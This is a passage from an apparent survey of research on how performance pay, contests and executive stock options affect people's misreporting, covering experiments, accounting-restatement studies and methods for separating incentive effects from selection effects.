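The call list mixed past donors, who pledged in 7.1% of calls, with strangers from the telephone directory, who pledged in 0.6%. The charity wanted workers to call everyone in order, but a worker could save time for past donors by skipping strangers and ticking a box such as "no answer". After each shift, the researchers compared the ticked boxes with the numbers actually dialled.

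On the fixed wage, 8 of the 16 workers (50%) marked at least one stranger as called whom they had not dialled, compared with 15 of 16 (94%) in the contest. The contest therefore added 44 percentage points. Without the fixed-wage group, someone who assumed that salaried workers never misreport would have attributed all 94% to the contest. Some of the eight fixed-wage workers may have made mistakes, and others may have disliked calling strangers.

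These false entries concerned the calls, not the pledges that determined who won. Flory and colleagues found no sign that the contest led workers to overstate pledges, even though it gave them a direct reason to. The share of workers with at least one pledge that never became a donation was 69% on the fixed wage, 63% in the plain contest and 72% in the contest with a raise.

This null result deserves only modest weight, because the groups were small and only about a third of all pledges turned into donations, so a few invented pledges could have gone unnoticed among the real ones that were never paid. Actual donations are better evidence against padding. Reported pledges per worker were a little more than twice as high in the contest with a raise as under the fixed wage, while donations received were almost ten times as high. Padding would have raised pledges more than donations. Hardly any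 workers removed past donors who had not been called from the list, although doing so would have deprived their rivals of good prospects.

With the surprise raise, 69% of workers marked undialled strangers as called, compared with 94% in the plain contest, although with so few workers the difference is only borderline statistically significant. Winning still paid $8 an hour more than losing, so the incentive was just as strong. Flory and colleagues think the workers were returning a favour. An extra $8 may also matter less to someone who already earns $16. Either way, a model based only on the rate of reward would not predict the drop.

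### Rewards for being believed

*The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (Thaler, 2023) reports an experiment that rewarded people for another person's judgement of their honesty, whereas the experiments above tied pay to a number. A sender learned the true answer to a question, such as whether undocumented immigrants in Texas committed violent felonies at a higher or lower rate than citizens, and sent a receiver either the true answer or the false one. The receiver then rated how likely the message was to be true. A higher rating gave some senders a better chance of a $100 bonus but had no effect on other senders' pay. Rewarding senders for being judged truthful raised the share of false messages by 7.3 percentage points, from a base of about 21%. The standard error was 2.5 points, so the effect is statistically significant.

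Rewarded senders sent more false messages when the false answer suited the receiver's political party, because receivers found such answers more believable. Unrewarded senders did not adapt their messages this way. When the truth was unwelcome to the receiver's party, the reward raised false messages by 10.7 points. Receivers knew how their senders earned money and had played the sender's part in a practice round, yet the reward changed their ratings by only 0.3 points, indistinguishable from zero.

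Thaler compared about 250 senders in this experiment. In a second experiment, senders chose between messages from a computer, and the effect was similar, at 8.5 points. Every sender knew the right answer, so the false messages are misreports in the strict sense, apart from some accidental clicks. The setup resembles the evaluator problem described earlier. The reward was meant to promote honesty but reduced it, because the judge did not always want to hear the truth.

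### When performance pay reduces lying

People sometimes misreport results to help a cause rather than themselves. A nurse, for example, may overstate the number of patients treated so that her clinic keeps its grant. *Cheating for the Cause* examines such misreporting in three experiments and finds that performance pay makes it less common.

The first experiment in *Cheating for the Cause* concerned a not-for-profit organisation. People with performance-based pay were less inclined than people with fixed pay to misreport for its social mission. The second concerned a for-profit company. Performance pay again reduced the inclination to misreport for a social mission, but had no such effect when the mission was not social. The third took place at a conference hosted by a real charity, where misreporting increased donations to the charity. Participants on performance pay misreported less.

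The proposed explanation concerns how people see themselves. Someone on fixed pay who inflates a figure to benefit a charity gains nothing from it and can think of the lie as generous. If the lie also raises her own pay, she cannot be sure she did it for the charity, so it threatens her belief that she is kind as well as her belief that she is honest.

Performance pay raises both sides of the earlier condition for misreporting: the gain from lying and the guilt. Suppose a false entry brings a charity money that a fundraiser values as much as £20 for herself, and lying makes her feel guilt equivalent to losing £10. She lies because the gain is larger. If the entry also earns her £3 in commission, her gain rises to £23, but her guilt may rise to £30 because the lie now looks like theft, in which case she reports truthfully. If no charity benefited, she would have no reason to lie under fixed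 pay, so commission could only tempt her to lie.

The callers in Flory and colleagues' experiment also worked for a charity, yet competitive pay increased their false entries. The two results are compatible because pretending to have called a stranger did nothing for the charity, which wanted new donors, so a caller could not have excused it as generosity. Performance pay can therefore increase or reduce misreporting, depending on who benefits from the false figure. The lack of an effect for the non-social mission supports this reading, because the same pay scheme changed behaviour only where a lie could serve a good cause.

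### Small stakes, short tasks and no career

The sums in these experiments are small. A lie earned $5 in Nichol's test and $3.60 a round in the word game, and winning the call-centre contest was worth $20 for the shift. The finding that stakes matter little applies to amounts that researchers can afford to pay. It is not direct evidence of what an executive would do if a lie would add millions to the value of their shares. Someone with the fixed guilt described earlier might refuse to lie for $5 but agree to for $5 million.

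Most participants also faced no risk. Cadsby and colleagues never mentioned an audit, and Nichol ruled out detection altogether. Checks could make misreporting rarer than it was in the laboratory, but their effect depends on what people know about them. Protte and Mir Djawadi added verification and a penalty to a die-roll task. When participants knew how the verification worked, cheating did not differ significantly between human and machine auditors. When the process was unclear, people cheated more with the machine auditor, and tended either to report honestly or to claim the maximum.

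How researchers present the chance to misreport may matter as much as the pay. In the word game, the instructions asked for an accurate count, and a third of participants on the piece rate over-claimed. In the experiment by Corgnet and colleagues, almost every worker inflated their recorded contributions when pay depended on them, but they did so with an on-screen option that they could reasonably have taken for part of the game. The absolute rates from such experiments are therefore a poor guide to any workplace, and the differences between schemes within one experiment are more informative.

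The largest omission in these experiments is that none lasts long enough to show how misreporting changes over time. The word game lasted seven paid minutes and the call-centre job one evening. Nichol points out that people who keep missing a target might come to accept lying as normal, or might stop trying. An employee who expects to stay has a reputation and future pay to lose, but she also has years to learn which figures nobody checks, and a small exaggeration this year may require a larger one next year to cover it.

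## Executive pay and accounting restatements

Chief executives (CEOs) of listed companies have the large stakes and long careers that the experiments lack. They help calculate the profits their companies report, and those who hold shares or options can gain if a higher reported profit lifts the share price. *CEO incentives and earnings management* (Bergstresser and Philippon, 2006) gives Xerox as an example. In April 2002 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company for inflating its results, partly by misallocating revenue from equipment leases. The settlement required Xerox to restate its accounts for 1997 to 2001, which cut reported revenue by $2.1 billion and net income by $1.4 billion. While its results were inflated, the CEO exercised options worth over $20 million, almost three times as much as in the previous five years.

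The case cannot show whether the options caused the misreporting, because many CEOs with options publish honest accounts. Researchers therefore compare many companies, which requires a sign of misreporting that is visible from outside.

### Three ways to spot a false account

A *restatement* is a corrected version of published accounts that broke the accounting rules. Suppose a company records £10 million of sales that customers have not yet agreed to. Its reported profit rises, and so does its share price. Later an auditor, a regulator or a new finance director questions the entry, and the company publishes corrected accounts for the earlier year. In *Do Executive Stock Options Generate Incentives for Earnings Management?*, Kedia (2003) reports that share prices fell by an average of 10% over the three days around 919 restatement announcements by American companies between January 1997 and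 June 2002.

The General Accounting Office, which carries out investigations for Congress, compiled the list of 919 restatements by searching news reports for variations of the word "restate". It left out routine corrections, such as those that follow a merger, but kept both large errors and fraud. A restatement therefore shows that the original accounts were wrong, but doesn't show that anyone knew it at the time. The SEC took enforcement action against only 35 of the 224 companies for which Kedia had data on executives' options. Some restatements may even have corrected profits that were too low, since the company's shares outperformed the market after 67 of the announcements, by an average of 5.7%.

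An *enforcement action* is stronger evidence of wrongdoing than a restatement, because the SEC publicly alleges that the company manipulated its accounts. But the SEC chooses its cases, and its choice may depend on what executives do with their options, so a link between pay and enforcement may partly reflect that choice. In Kedia's data, executives at companies that faced enforcement had exercised more than twice as many options beforehand as executives at other restating companies. There was no such difference in option grants. Kedia notes that insider-trading law covers exercising options and selling the resulting shares, whereas nobody regulated grants in the same way.

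Researchers can measure *discretionary accruals* even if nobody has caught the company misreporting. Accruals are the difference between a company's profit and its cash flow. If a company sells £100 of goods on credit in December, it records the sale before receiving any cash and subtracts an estimate of what customers will never pay. Managers choose that estimate, so the sale adds £97 to the year's income if they choose £3 and £90 if they choose £10.

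Some accruals are a normal part of business, so researchers use a statistical model to predict them. Bergstresser and Philippon used a common one:

predicted accruals = *a*₀ + *a*₁ × (1/assets) + *a*₂ × change in sales + *a*₃ × plant and equipment,

where accruals, the change in sales, and plant and equipment are all expressed as fractions of the company's assets. The model is fitted to many companies at once, and whatever it fails to predict counts as discretionary. If it predicts accruals of 4% of assets and a company has 9%, the discretionary part is 5%. That remainder includes honest but unusual estimates along with the model's own errors. An optimistic estimate is also not a misreport unless the manager had evidence against it.

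Different measures can give different results for the same companies. Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker (2010), in *Chief Executive Officer Equity Incentives and Accounting Irregularities*, sorted CEOs into fifths by delta, the amount their wealth changes with the share price. They counted restatements that suggested manipulation, shareholder lawsuits that alleged it, and SEC enforcement actions across 13,706 company-years from 2001 to 2005.

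| CEOs by delta | Restatements | Lawsuits | Enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 68 | 45 | 12 |
| Second | 98 | 66 | 33 |
| Middle | 108 | 90 | 27 |
| Fourth | 99 | 131 | 45 |
| Highest fifth | 91 | 132 | 40 |

Lawsuits and enforcement actions were about three times as common in the highest fifth as in the lowest, while restatements were most common in the middle. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of pay, because CEOs with a high delta tend to run larger companies, which may attract more lawsuits regardless of their accounting. The positive link with delta disappeared when the researchers matched CEOs in similar circumstances.

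### Options, but not shares or bonuses

Burns and Kedia (2006), in *The impact of performance-based compensation on misreporting*, used restatements to measure misreporting. They compared 266 company-years of misreporting with all the other company-years in ExecuComp, a database of executive pay at about 1,500 large American companies, for 1995 to 2002. They calculated the sensitivity of each part of a CEO's pay, meaning how much its value would change with the share price.

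Burns and Kedia found that the more sensitive the CEO's options were to the share price, the more likely the company was to have misreported. This relation was statistically significant, but they found no significant relation for restricted stock (shares the CEO cannot sell until meeting certain conditions), the CEO's other shares, long-term incentive payouts, or salary plus bonus.

Options and shares both gain value when the share price rises, so if wanting a higher price were enough to produce misreporting, large shareholdings should predict it as options do. The lack of a significant relation for shares suggests that protection from loss also matters, because options limit the owner's loss when the price falls after discovery, while shares expose the owner to the whole fall. This result does not prove that shares have no effect.

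Kedia's earlier study gives some idea of how large the relation between option grants and restatements is. Companies whose share prices fell sharply on a restatement had granted their top executives about 50% more options over the previous five years than companies of similar size in the same industry. The percentage of companies that restated was also more than twice as high in the fifth with the largest grants as in the fifth with the smallest. However, the companies whose share prices fell were growing faster and were shorter of finance than the comparison companies, and either difference could encourage misreporting on its own.

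Harris and Bromiley's *Financial Misrepresentation, Executive Compensation, and Firm Performance* (2005), a conference version of work they published in 2007, matched 435 restating companies with others of similar sales in the same industry. In their statistical model, the probability of misreporting more than doubled as options rose from none of the CEO's pay to all of it. The probability stayed low until options exceeded 76% of pay, a level that a third of the sample reached, and then climbed steeply. In the top category, companies had a 21% chance of misreporting within five years. This pattern resembles the effect of the fixed cost of lying described earlier, where lying jumps only once the reward is strong enough.

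Bonuses showed no significant relation in this study either, which is surprising because a target bonus almost tripled false claims in the word game. This may be because the average bonus was only $350,000, compared with $5.7 million for the average option grant. A bonus's share of pay also does not show whether the CEO was close to reaching a target, which is when theory predicts the strongest temptation.

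Company performance, as well as pay, predicted misreporting. Companies whose return on assets was far below their industry's had a predicted five-year probability of misreporting above 40%. A return far above the previous year's also raised the probability, perhaps because managers struggled to repeat an exceptional year. Many of the restatements may not have involved deceit. The business news site Management Issues reports that Harris and Bromiley linked only about one in ten of them to fraud and illegal practices.

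### Options worth a fortune and options worth nothing

Even researchers who blame options disagree about which ones matter. An option is *in the money* if the current share price is above the price at which its holder may buy, so exercising it would bring an immediate profit. It is *out of the money* if the share price is below that level, which makes exercising it pointless.

Efendi, Srivastava and Swanson (2007), in *Why do corporate managers misstate financial statements?*, found that misstatements were more likely when CEOs held options that were already very valuable. They compared 95 companies that restated their accounts at the end of the 1990s stock-market bubble with 95 similar companies that did not. According to CBS News' *Another Reason to Cut Executives' Stock Options*, CEOs of restating companies held options worth an average of about $50 million, or 46 times their salary, compared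 with $9 million, or six times salary, at the other companies. The article also reports that a restatement was 43% more likely when holdings were worth 53 times salary and 56% more likely when they were worth 136 times salary, but it gives no baseline for either figure.

Efendi and colleagues also found more misstatements at companies that were raising new capital, had to keep their earnings above a level their lenders set, or had a CEO who chaired the board. A company trying to satisfy its lenders has a reason to inflate profits even if its CEO earns a fixed salary.

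Zhang, Bartol and colleagues, in *CEOs on the Edge* (2008), reached nearly the opposite conclusion about options. Among 2,532 companies between 1996 and 2001, they identified 365 cases of overstated earnings at 225 companies, checking each restatement against news reports and official filings. CEOs with more out-of-the-money options were more likely to have overstated earnings. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of these options multiplied the odds by 10.6.

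That estimate is very imprecise. Zhang and colleagues' standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 60. In-the-money options appeared to reduce the odds, but the result was only borderline significant. The researchers also report that owning shares made manipulation less likely, but the estimated effect is smaller than its standard error, so the data provide little support for this.

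One explanation of how stock options affect misreporting draws on *prospect theory*, which holds that people tend to avoid risk when they have a gain to protect and accept it when they hope to escape a loss. A CEO who receives options begins to think of their expected value as his own money. If the share price then drops below the exercise price, he feels poorer and may gamble on a false report to recover what he thought he had. A CEO whose options are deep in the money has a gain to protect, so he tends to avoid that gamble.

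The findings may conflict partly because the studies measured options differently. Efendi and colleagues used their dollar value, while Zhang and colleagues counted them because they lacked the data to value out-of-the-money options. A count gives the same weight to an option that would earn 10 cents as to one that would earn $50. For in-the-money options in Zhang's data, the correlation between the number held and the profit available from exercising them was only 0.58.

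Misreporting and option gains may also cause each other. A misreport that raises the share price can put a CEO's options in the money, so a researcher who values them before the accounts are corrected may find large gains that the misreporting helped to create.

In theory, in-the-money options could encourage either more or less misreporting than out-of-the-money options, depending on when the CEO expects to cash in. Suppose that a misreport would raise the share price by £2 and that the CEO has options to buy at £10. If the shares trade at £12, the exercise value of each option rises by £2. If they trade at £7, the misreport raises the price only to £9, and the option is still not worth exercising. In a model by Kadan and Yang (2016), options deeper in the money therefore lead to more earnings management at the vesting date, when the manager can first exercise them. But a CEO who will hold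 his options for years also has to consider the fall in the share price after the misreport is discovered. That prospect deters him less if his options are out of the money, because they have no exercise value to lose.

The 2013 study by Armstrong and colleagues supports the importance of limited losses. In their data, vega, the sensitivity of wealth to the volatility of the share price, predicted misreporting, but delta, the sensitivity of wealth to the share price itself, did not. This held whether they measured misreporting by accruals, restatements or enforcement actions. The result does not fully support Zhang and colleagues, however, because volatility has little effect on the value of an option far out of the money.

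### Earnings management without a restatement

Bergstresser and Philippon looked for manipulation that might never lead to a restatement. They used 8,870 company-years from 1994 to 2000 and divided the companies at $1 billion of assets. For each CEO they calculated an incentive ratio,

gain from a 1% rise in the share price / (that gain + salary + bonus).

A CEO who would gain $500,000 from a 1% rise in the share price and earns $1.5 million in salary and bonus has a ratio of 25%, close to the average. The researchers' main outcome was the size of a company's accruals, regardless of whether they raised or lowered profit, because shifting profit between years produces both kinds.

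The middle half of the CEOs had ratios between 8.3% and 34.5%. Among the smaller companies, an increase from the bottom to the top of that range was associated with accruals that were larger by 3% of assets, or by 2% after allowing for differences in size, age, industry, growth prospects and other characteristics. Accruals at these companies averaged 8.9% of assets. At larger companies, the same increase was associated with a rise of only about 0.4% of assets, compared with an average of 6.2%.

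Most of the alternative measures gave similar results, but when Bergstresser and Philippon calculated accruals from the smaller companies' cash-flow statements, the relation was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level. They also concede that they could not observe growth opportunities directly. Fast-growing companies may both pay in options and have large accruals, without either causing the other.

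CEOs appeared to take advantage of high accruals. In years when a company's accruals were in the top tenth, its CEO exercised additional options equal to 0.022% of the company's market value, after allowing for the company's other characteristics. For a company worth $1 billion, that is an extra $220,000. This makes innocent explanations for the accruals less plausible, though a CEO may also exercise options simply because the share price has risen.

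### A null result for fraud

Erickson, Hanlon and Maydew (2006), in *Is There a Link between Executive Equity Incentives and Accounting Fraud?*, used the strictest measure of misreporting, an SEC accusation of accounting fraud. They compared 50 companies that the SEC had accused between 1996 and 2003 with two separate groups of companies that it had not. They measured executives' incentives from shares and options in several ways and found no consistent link with fraud.

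The conclusion may have changed during the work. An undated note in Compliance Week, *link between executive comp and accounting fraud*, describes a study in which professors at the universities of Chicago, Michigan and North Carolina examined 50 frauds. According to the note, fraud became more probable as the stock-based share of executive pay rose. The number of frauds suggests that this was an earlier draft of the same study. If so, the positive finding did not hold up in further testing.

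With only 50 accused companies, Erickson and colleagues could have missed a moderate effect. Small samples also make results sensitive to which companies a researcher includes. Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker's review describes a later study of 53 enforcement cases from 1992 to 2001, which used a similar measure of incentives and found a strong positive link with unrestricted shares. That result also contradicts Burns and Kedia, who found no significant relation for shares. The same review contrasts Harris and Bromiley's results with a study of restatements from the same years that found no link with options.

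Eight of the ten studies in that review report some positive association, but they find it in different parts of pay: options in general, unexercisable options, unrestricted shares, or shares and options together. A researcher who tests several components has several chances of finding one that reaches statistical significance by luck, so positive results for different components are weaker evidence than repeated positive results for the same one.

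Pay can also encourage fraud without producing a visible link between the two. Laux and Laux (2006), in *Board Committees, CEO Compensation, and Earnings Management*, model a board that both sets the CEO's pay and oversees the accounts. Performance pay gives the CEO a reason to manipulate earnings, but it also gives the board a reason to watch more closely. If these effects roughly cancel out, companies with strong incentives will show no more fraud than others. Incentives could therefore still encourage fraud where oversight is weak, even if a study finds no overall link, as Erickson and colleagues' did.

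### Boards change pay after a restatement

Cheng and Farber show in *Earnings Restatements, Changes in CEO Compensation, and Firm Performance* that misreporting also affects pay. They followed CEO pay at companies with 289 restatements, from the year before the announcement to the second year after it. The share of pay that came from options fell by 5.6 percentage points at these companies and rose by 2.6 points at comparison companies, a difference of 8.2 points. Total pay did not change significantly, because boards replaced options with salary.

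About half of the companies changed their CEO after the restatement, but this does not explain the fall in option grants, which affected both new CEOs and those who stayed. The companies that reduced option pay also performed better afterwards, which Cheng and Farber read as a sign that the earlier incentives had been too strong. Boards that had granted the most options were the most likely to cut back. Some of that could be unusually large grants returning to normal, although the overall fall remained after the researchers controlled for company size, growth and other influences on option pay.

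Because of such cuts, a study's result can depend on when pay is measured. Suppose that options make up 60% of pay at a company while it misreports, and that its board cuts them to 50% after the restatement. If similar honest companies pay 55% in options, a researcher will find a positive link between options and misreporting when using pay from the misreporting period, but a negative link when using pay from after the restatement.

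### The misreporting nobody found

In studies of restatements and enforcement actions, a company that inflated its profits but was not caught counts as honest, so the comparison group contains an unknown number of misreporters. Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker acknowledge that this limits their own study and earlier ones.

*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, to estimate how much corporate fraud goes undetected. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors in 2002 and came under unusually close scrutiny. If fraud was no more common among these clients than at other companies, any extra fraud detected among them is fraud that would normally stay hidden. In a hypothetical example, if close scrutiny exposes fraud at nine in every 100 former Andersen clients and ordinary checks expose it at three in every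 100 other companies, ordinary checks catch about a third of cases.

Dyck and colleagues also found that roughly a third of corporate fraud is detected. They estimate that about 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in a given year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%. The extra scrutiny their estimate relies on probably missed some cases, so the hidden share may be larger than two-thirds.

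Undetected cases don't change the ratio between two groups' misreporting rates if detection is equally likely in both. Suppose that 15% of companies that pay executives heavily in stock options misreport, that 10% of other companies do, and that a third of the misreporters in each group are caught. Researchers then observe rates of 5% and 3.3%. The gap shrinks from 5 percentage points to about 1.7, but the first rate is still one and a half times the second.

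Unequal detection can create a false link between option pay and misreporting or hide a real one. Suppose 10% of companies misreport, both among those with heavy option pay and among the others. If 40% of the misreporters with heavy option pay are caught but only 30% of the others, the observed rates are 4% and 3%, and options appear to increase misreporting when they have no effect. If instead the true rates are 15% with heavy option pay and 10% without, and 20% and 30% of misreporters are caught respectively, both observed rates are 3% and the real effect is hidden.

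Either kind of error is plausible. Large option exercises may attract the SEC's attention, which would make misreporting by CEOs with many options easier to find. But Srivastava, one of Efendi's co-researchers, told CBS News that such CEOs may avoid cashing in so that regulators and investors don't notice them, which would make their misreporting harder to find.

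## Separating the effect of incentives from the selection of people

Even if every misreport were detected, a higher rate of misreporting at companies that pay heavily in options could come from the options or from the kind of executive who accepts them.

### Four groups instead of two

Suppose, as an invented example, that a large employer asks its sales staff to choose between fixed pay and performance pay. It then holds a lottery that gives some of them the scheme they chose and others the scheme they turned down. An auditor later finds that these percentages of staff misreported:

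| | Received fixed pay | Received performance pay |
|---|---|---|
| Chose fixed pay | 10% | 18% |
| Chose performance pay | 16% | 30% |

An ordinary employer gives everyone the scheme they chose, so it sees only the 10% and the 30%. There are two ways to split the 20-percentage-point gap between incentives and selection.

One way to separate the two effects is to change the pay first and then the people. Moving staff who chose fixed pay onto performance pay raises their misreporting from 10% to 18%, an incentive effect of 8 points. Misreporting is 30% among staff who chose performance pay, so the remaining 12 points of the 20-point gap are a selection effect.

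The other way is to change the people first and then the pay. Under fixed pay, staff who chose fixed pay misreport at a rate of 10% and staff who chose performance pay at a rate of 16%, so the selection effect is 6 points. Moving the second group to performance pay raises its rate to 30%, so the incentive effect is 14 points.

Both splits are correct, but which one applies depends on the employer's current pay scheme. An employer whose staff chose fixed pay should expect misreporting to rise by 8 points if it introduces performance pay, and by another 12 if people who prefer performance pay later replace those staff. An employer whose staff chose performance pay can expect misreporting to fall by 14 points if it switches to fixed pay, and by the other 6 only as those staff turn over.

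The splits differ because the people who chose performance pay also respond to it more strongly, by 14 points instead of 8. If both groups responded equally, both orders would give the same split. Averaging the two splits gives 11 points for incentives and 9 for selection, but this is only a convention for equally dividing the extra 6 points that arise when people who prefer performance pay receive it.

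An experiment that assigns everyone's pay at random, like most of those described earlier, measures a weighted average of the two incentive effects. If 40% of the staff prefer performance pay, the measured effect would be 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 14 = 10.4 points. That would understate the 14-point effect on the people who hold performance-paid jobs in practice.

### Filling the missing cells

Real employers rarely use a lottery to overrule their staff's choices, but researchers have found ways to create the two missing groups. Leaver, Ozier and colleagues did so with primary-school teachers in Rwanda (*Recruitment, effort, and retention effects of performance contracts for civil servants*, 2021).

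Researchers divided teacher recruitment in six districts into 18 labour markets, one for each combination of district and subject group. A first lottery decided whether the jobs in each market were advertised with performance pay or fixed pay. After the new teachers had been placed, a surprise second lottery decided which of the two contracts each of 164 schools would use. Some teachers who had applied for fixed pay therefore worked for performance pay, and some who had applied for performance pay worked for fixed pay. A signing bonus ensured that no recruit was worse off from the change, and none refused the new contract.

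The performance contract paid 100,000 Rwandan francs, about 15% of a year's salary, to the top fifth of teachers in a district. Each teacher's score combined pupils' learning with the teacher's attendance, lesson preparation and classroom teaching. The fixed contract paid every teacher 20,000 francs, so the two contracts cost the same on average.

Comparing teachers who answered the same kind of advertisement but worked under different contracts shows the effect of incentives. By the second year, performance pay had raised pupils' learning by 0.16 standard deviations through incentives alone. The total effect, including selection, was 0.20, so selection accounted for about 0.04. Leaver and colleagues found no evidence that the contract's effect depended on which advertisement a teacher had answered, so it made little difference here which effect was calculated first.

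Teachers recruited with the promise of performance pay gave away less money than other recruits in a game meant to measure intrinsic motivation, yet their pupils learned at least as much. Less generous recruits might be more willing to lie, but the trial did not measure whether teachers made false reports. It may also understate how strongly people sort themselves when they can choose between the two pay schemes. Each labour market offered only one scheme, so teachers who mildly preferred the other could still apply.

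An experimenter can also recover the missing groups by randomising which options people are offered, without overruling anyone's choice. *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts* (Herbst, 2026) did this with people hired online to enter data. Some could work only for a piece rate, while others could choose between the piece rate and an hourly wage.

Suppose again that 40% of the invented sales staff prefer performance pay. The employer offers one random group only fixed pay. In that group, those who prefer fixed pay misreport at 10% and those who prefer performance pay misreport at 16%, so the overall rate is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 16% = 12.4%. The employer lets a second random group choose between fixed and performance pay. The 60% who choose fixed pay misreport at 10% and the 40% who choose performance pay misreport at 30%, so the overall rate is 18%.

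Offering the choice therefore raised misreporting by 5.6 points. Only the 40% who took performance pay can have caused the rise, so their own rate must have gone up by 5.6 / 0.4 = 14 points. In general,

incentive effect on those who accept = (average with the choice − average without it) / share who accept.

Incentives account for 14 points of the 20-point gap, so selection accounts for the other 6. This is one of the two ways to split the gap, and the employer found it without making anyone work under a scheme they had turned down. The employer could find the other split by offering a third group only performance pay.

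Herbst found that hourly pay reduced the value of workers' output by 8.7% of the average, with a standard error of 3.1 points. To study selection, he varied the hourly wage on offer. Before work began, he raised the pay of some people who had accepted low offers to the highest wage. He could then compare people who worked for the same wage but had accepted different ones. When the offer was 10% higher, the additional worker it attracted was more productive by 1.9% of the average. The pattern remained after he controlled for workers' demographics and experience, so employers could not easily have screened for this difference in productivity.

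This experiment also measured output, not lying. Applying its method to lying requires assuming that the offer of a choice affects behaviour only through the contract a person ends up with. That assumption may not hold, because someone who chose a contest might feel more responsible for competing fairly than someone assigned to it.

### Whether liars choose contests

Experiments that let people both lie and choose their pay scheme address this question more directly. In *Selection, Tournaments, and Dishonesty*, Faravelli, Friesen and Gangadharan (2014) gave 119 participants at the University of Queensland sheets of 20 number grids and five minutes to find two numbers in each grid that added up to 10. Participants then put the sheet in a box and reported their score on a separate slip. Participants had no reason to fear discovery, but the researchers later matched the sheets to the slips.

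Every participant tried two payment schemes, and about half started with each one. The piece rate paid one Australian dollar for each grid reported as solved. The tournament paired participants at random and paid two dollars for each grid reported to whoever reported more, and nothing to the other. Participants then chose one of the two schemes for a third round.

When the researchers imposed the schemes, 45% of participants over-claimed on the piece rate and 63% in the tournament. The average over-claim rose from 3.3 grids to 4.2, while the number of grids solved correctly fell. Since the same people worked under both schemes, the incentives caused the increase in over-claiming.

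About a third of participants then chose the tournament. The share was 40% among those who had lied under both schemes and 24% among those who had lied under neither. After the researchers allowed for sex, attitude to risk and other characteristics, earlier lying raised the probability of choosing the tournament by between 9 and 16 percentage points, depending on how they measured it.

Some of these lies may have been slips. When Faravelli and colleagues treated an isolated over-claim of one grid as a mistake, lying in the tournament no longer clearly predicted which pay scheme participants chose, but lying on the piece rate still did. They suggest that lying on the piece rate is a better sign of a person's inclination to lie, because the tournament also pushes some otherwise honest people to lie. Participants' own explanations are consistent with dishonest people preferring the tournament.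 Those who said they planned to cheat chose it more often, and nobody who said that others were dishonest chose it.

The third round fits this account less well. Liars tended to choose the tournament and more honest participants the piece rate, so if people had behaved as before, the share of liars should have been above 63% in the tournament and below 45% on the piece rate. The actual shares were 66% and 59%, so lying had become much more common on the piece rate.

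One likely reason is that lying carried over from round to round. Participants who started with the tournament lied more on the piece rate afterwards than those who started with the piece rate. By the third round everyone had been through a tournament, so the final comparison mixes selection with the after-effects of earlier incentives. The average over-claim fits the account better. It was 5.6 grids when participants chose the tournament and 4.2 when they chose the piece rate. That difference was not significant in a simple comparison, but it was in regressions that allowed for the order of the schemes.

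In *Don't hate the player, hate the game*, Dutcher, Glätzle-Rützler and Ryvkin (2016) reached the opposite conclusion about sorting. Their 196 participants added up sets of five two-digit numbers for five minutes, at a piece rate of €0.30 per correct answer. Participants did not learn until they had finished that they would mark their own work. By then the researchers had replaced their pens with ones of a different colour, so nobody could pass off a late answer as an earlier one.

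In a second round, 50 people repeated the piece rate, 50 had to enter a contest and 96 chose between the two. In the contest, the person in each pair who reported more answers earned €0.50 per answer, and the other earned €0.10 per answer.

The contest sharply increased lying. People whom the researchers assigned to it over-claimed by 5.0 answers on average, compared with 0.7 for those who repeated the piece rate. Almost all of the increase came from participants who believed they were worse at the task than others. They over-claimed by 9.6 answers on average, compared with 0.9 for the rest.

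People who had lied more in the first round were no more likely to choose the contest. Each additional over-claimed answer was associated with a 4 percentage point lower probability of choosing it (95% confidence interval roughly −9 to +1). People who chose the contest also did not keep more money for themselves in a separate sharing game.

| | Faravelli and colleagues | Dutcher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
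| People who chose a scheme | 119 | 96 |
| Schemes tried before choosing | Piece rate and tournament | Piece rate only |
| Average over-claim on the earlier piece rate | 3.3 grids | 0.6 answers |
| Loser's pay | Nothing | €0.10 an answer |
| Did earlier liars prefer the contest? | Yes | No |

Both teams found that contests cause lying. Lying rose from 45% to 63% in the Australian experiment, which is not the "very small" increase that Dutcher and colleagues describe. The teams' disagreement about sorting may come largely from how much participants lied in each experiment. In Dutcher and colleagues' first round, participants solved about 19 problems on average and over-claimed by only 0.6. Some of that could be careless marking, which would be a poor measure of a person's honesty and would hide a real link between honesty and the choice of scheme.

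Dutcher and colleagues offer another explanation. Only 10 of the 20 grids in the Australian experiment had a solution. Participants knew that some were impossible but not which ones, so they may have felt entitled to claim credit for the time they wasted on them. In that case, some of the lying under the piece rate reflected a grievance about the task rather than a general willingness to lie. It is less clear why aggrieved people would prefer a tournament.

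The two experiments also differ in what people knew when they chose. The Australian participants had already competed once, and many had lied while doing so. A person who is honest on a piece rate but would lie to win a contest looks honest in Dutcher and colleagues' first round, so their measure could miss people who enter a contest intending to cheat. The researchers did find weak performers who chose the contest and then lied by more than they expected others to.

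However, people who chose the contest over-claimed by 2.4 answers on average, compared with 5.0 among those who had no choice. If the contest had mainly attracted people who planned to lie, those who chose it should have lied more. The sample was small, so the difference could be due to chance, and it was only borderline significant even after adjusting for other characteristics. Dutcher and colleagues suggest that people may take more responsibility for their behaviour in a scheme they have chosen themselves.

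The Australian results show a similar pattern for effort. Participants who had never lied and who chose the tournament solved 5.0 grids on average, up from 2.4 when the researchers imposed it. If choosing a scheme changes how people behave in it, randomised choices no longer cleanly separate incentives from selection, because people who accept an offer differ from the others both in how they are paid and in having made a choice.

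Selection may also work by keeping honest people away. In Dutcher and colleagues' experiment, participants were 4.6 percentage points less likely to enter the contest for each additional answer they expected others to over-claim in it. Strong performers who stayed on the piece rate expected an average over-claim of 4.5 answers in the contest but only 0.4 on the piece rate. A scheme with a reputation for cheating could therefore lose able and honest applicants even if it doesn't especially attract liars.

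Employers also select people. In *Cheating in Labour Markets* (Drouvelis and Kocher, 2021), participants reported their own scores on a similar number task, and others acting as managers saw the scores and made wage offers. Managers offered more when workers had been able to inflate their scores, even though they knew the scores were unchecked. The workers did not respond to the higher wages with better work in a later round that was checked. The experiment suggests how a firm that recruits on unverified results could end up with more people who inflate them, but it does not measure the selection effect because nobody chose a pay scheme.

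### Matching chief executives who look alike

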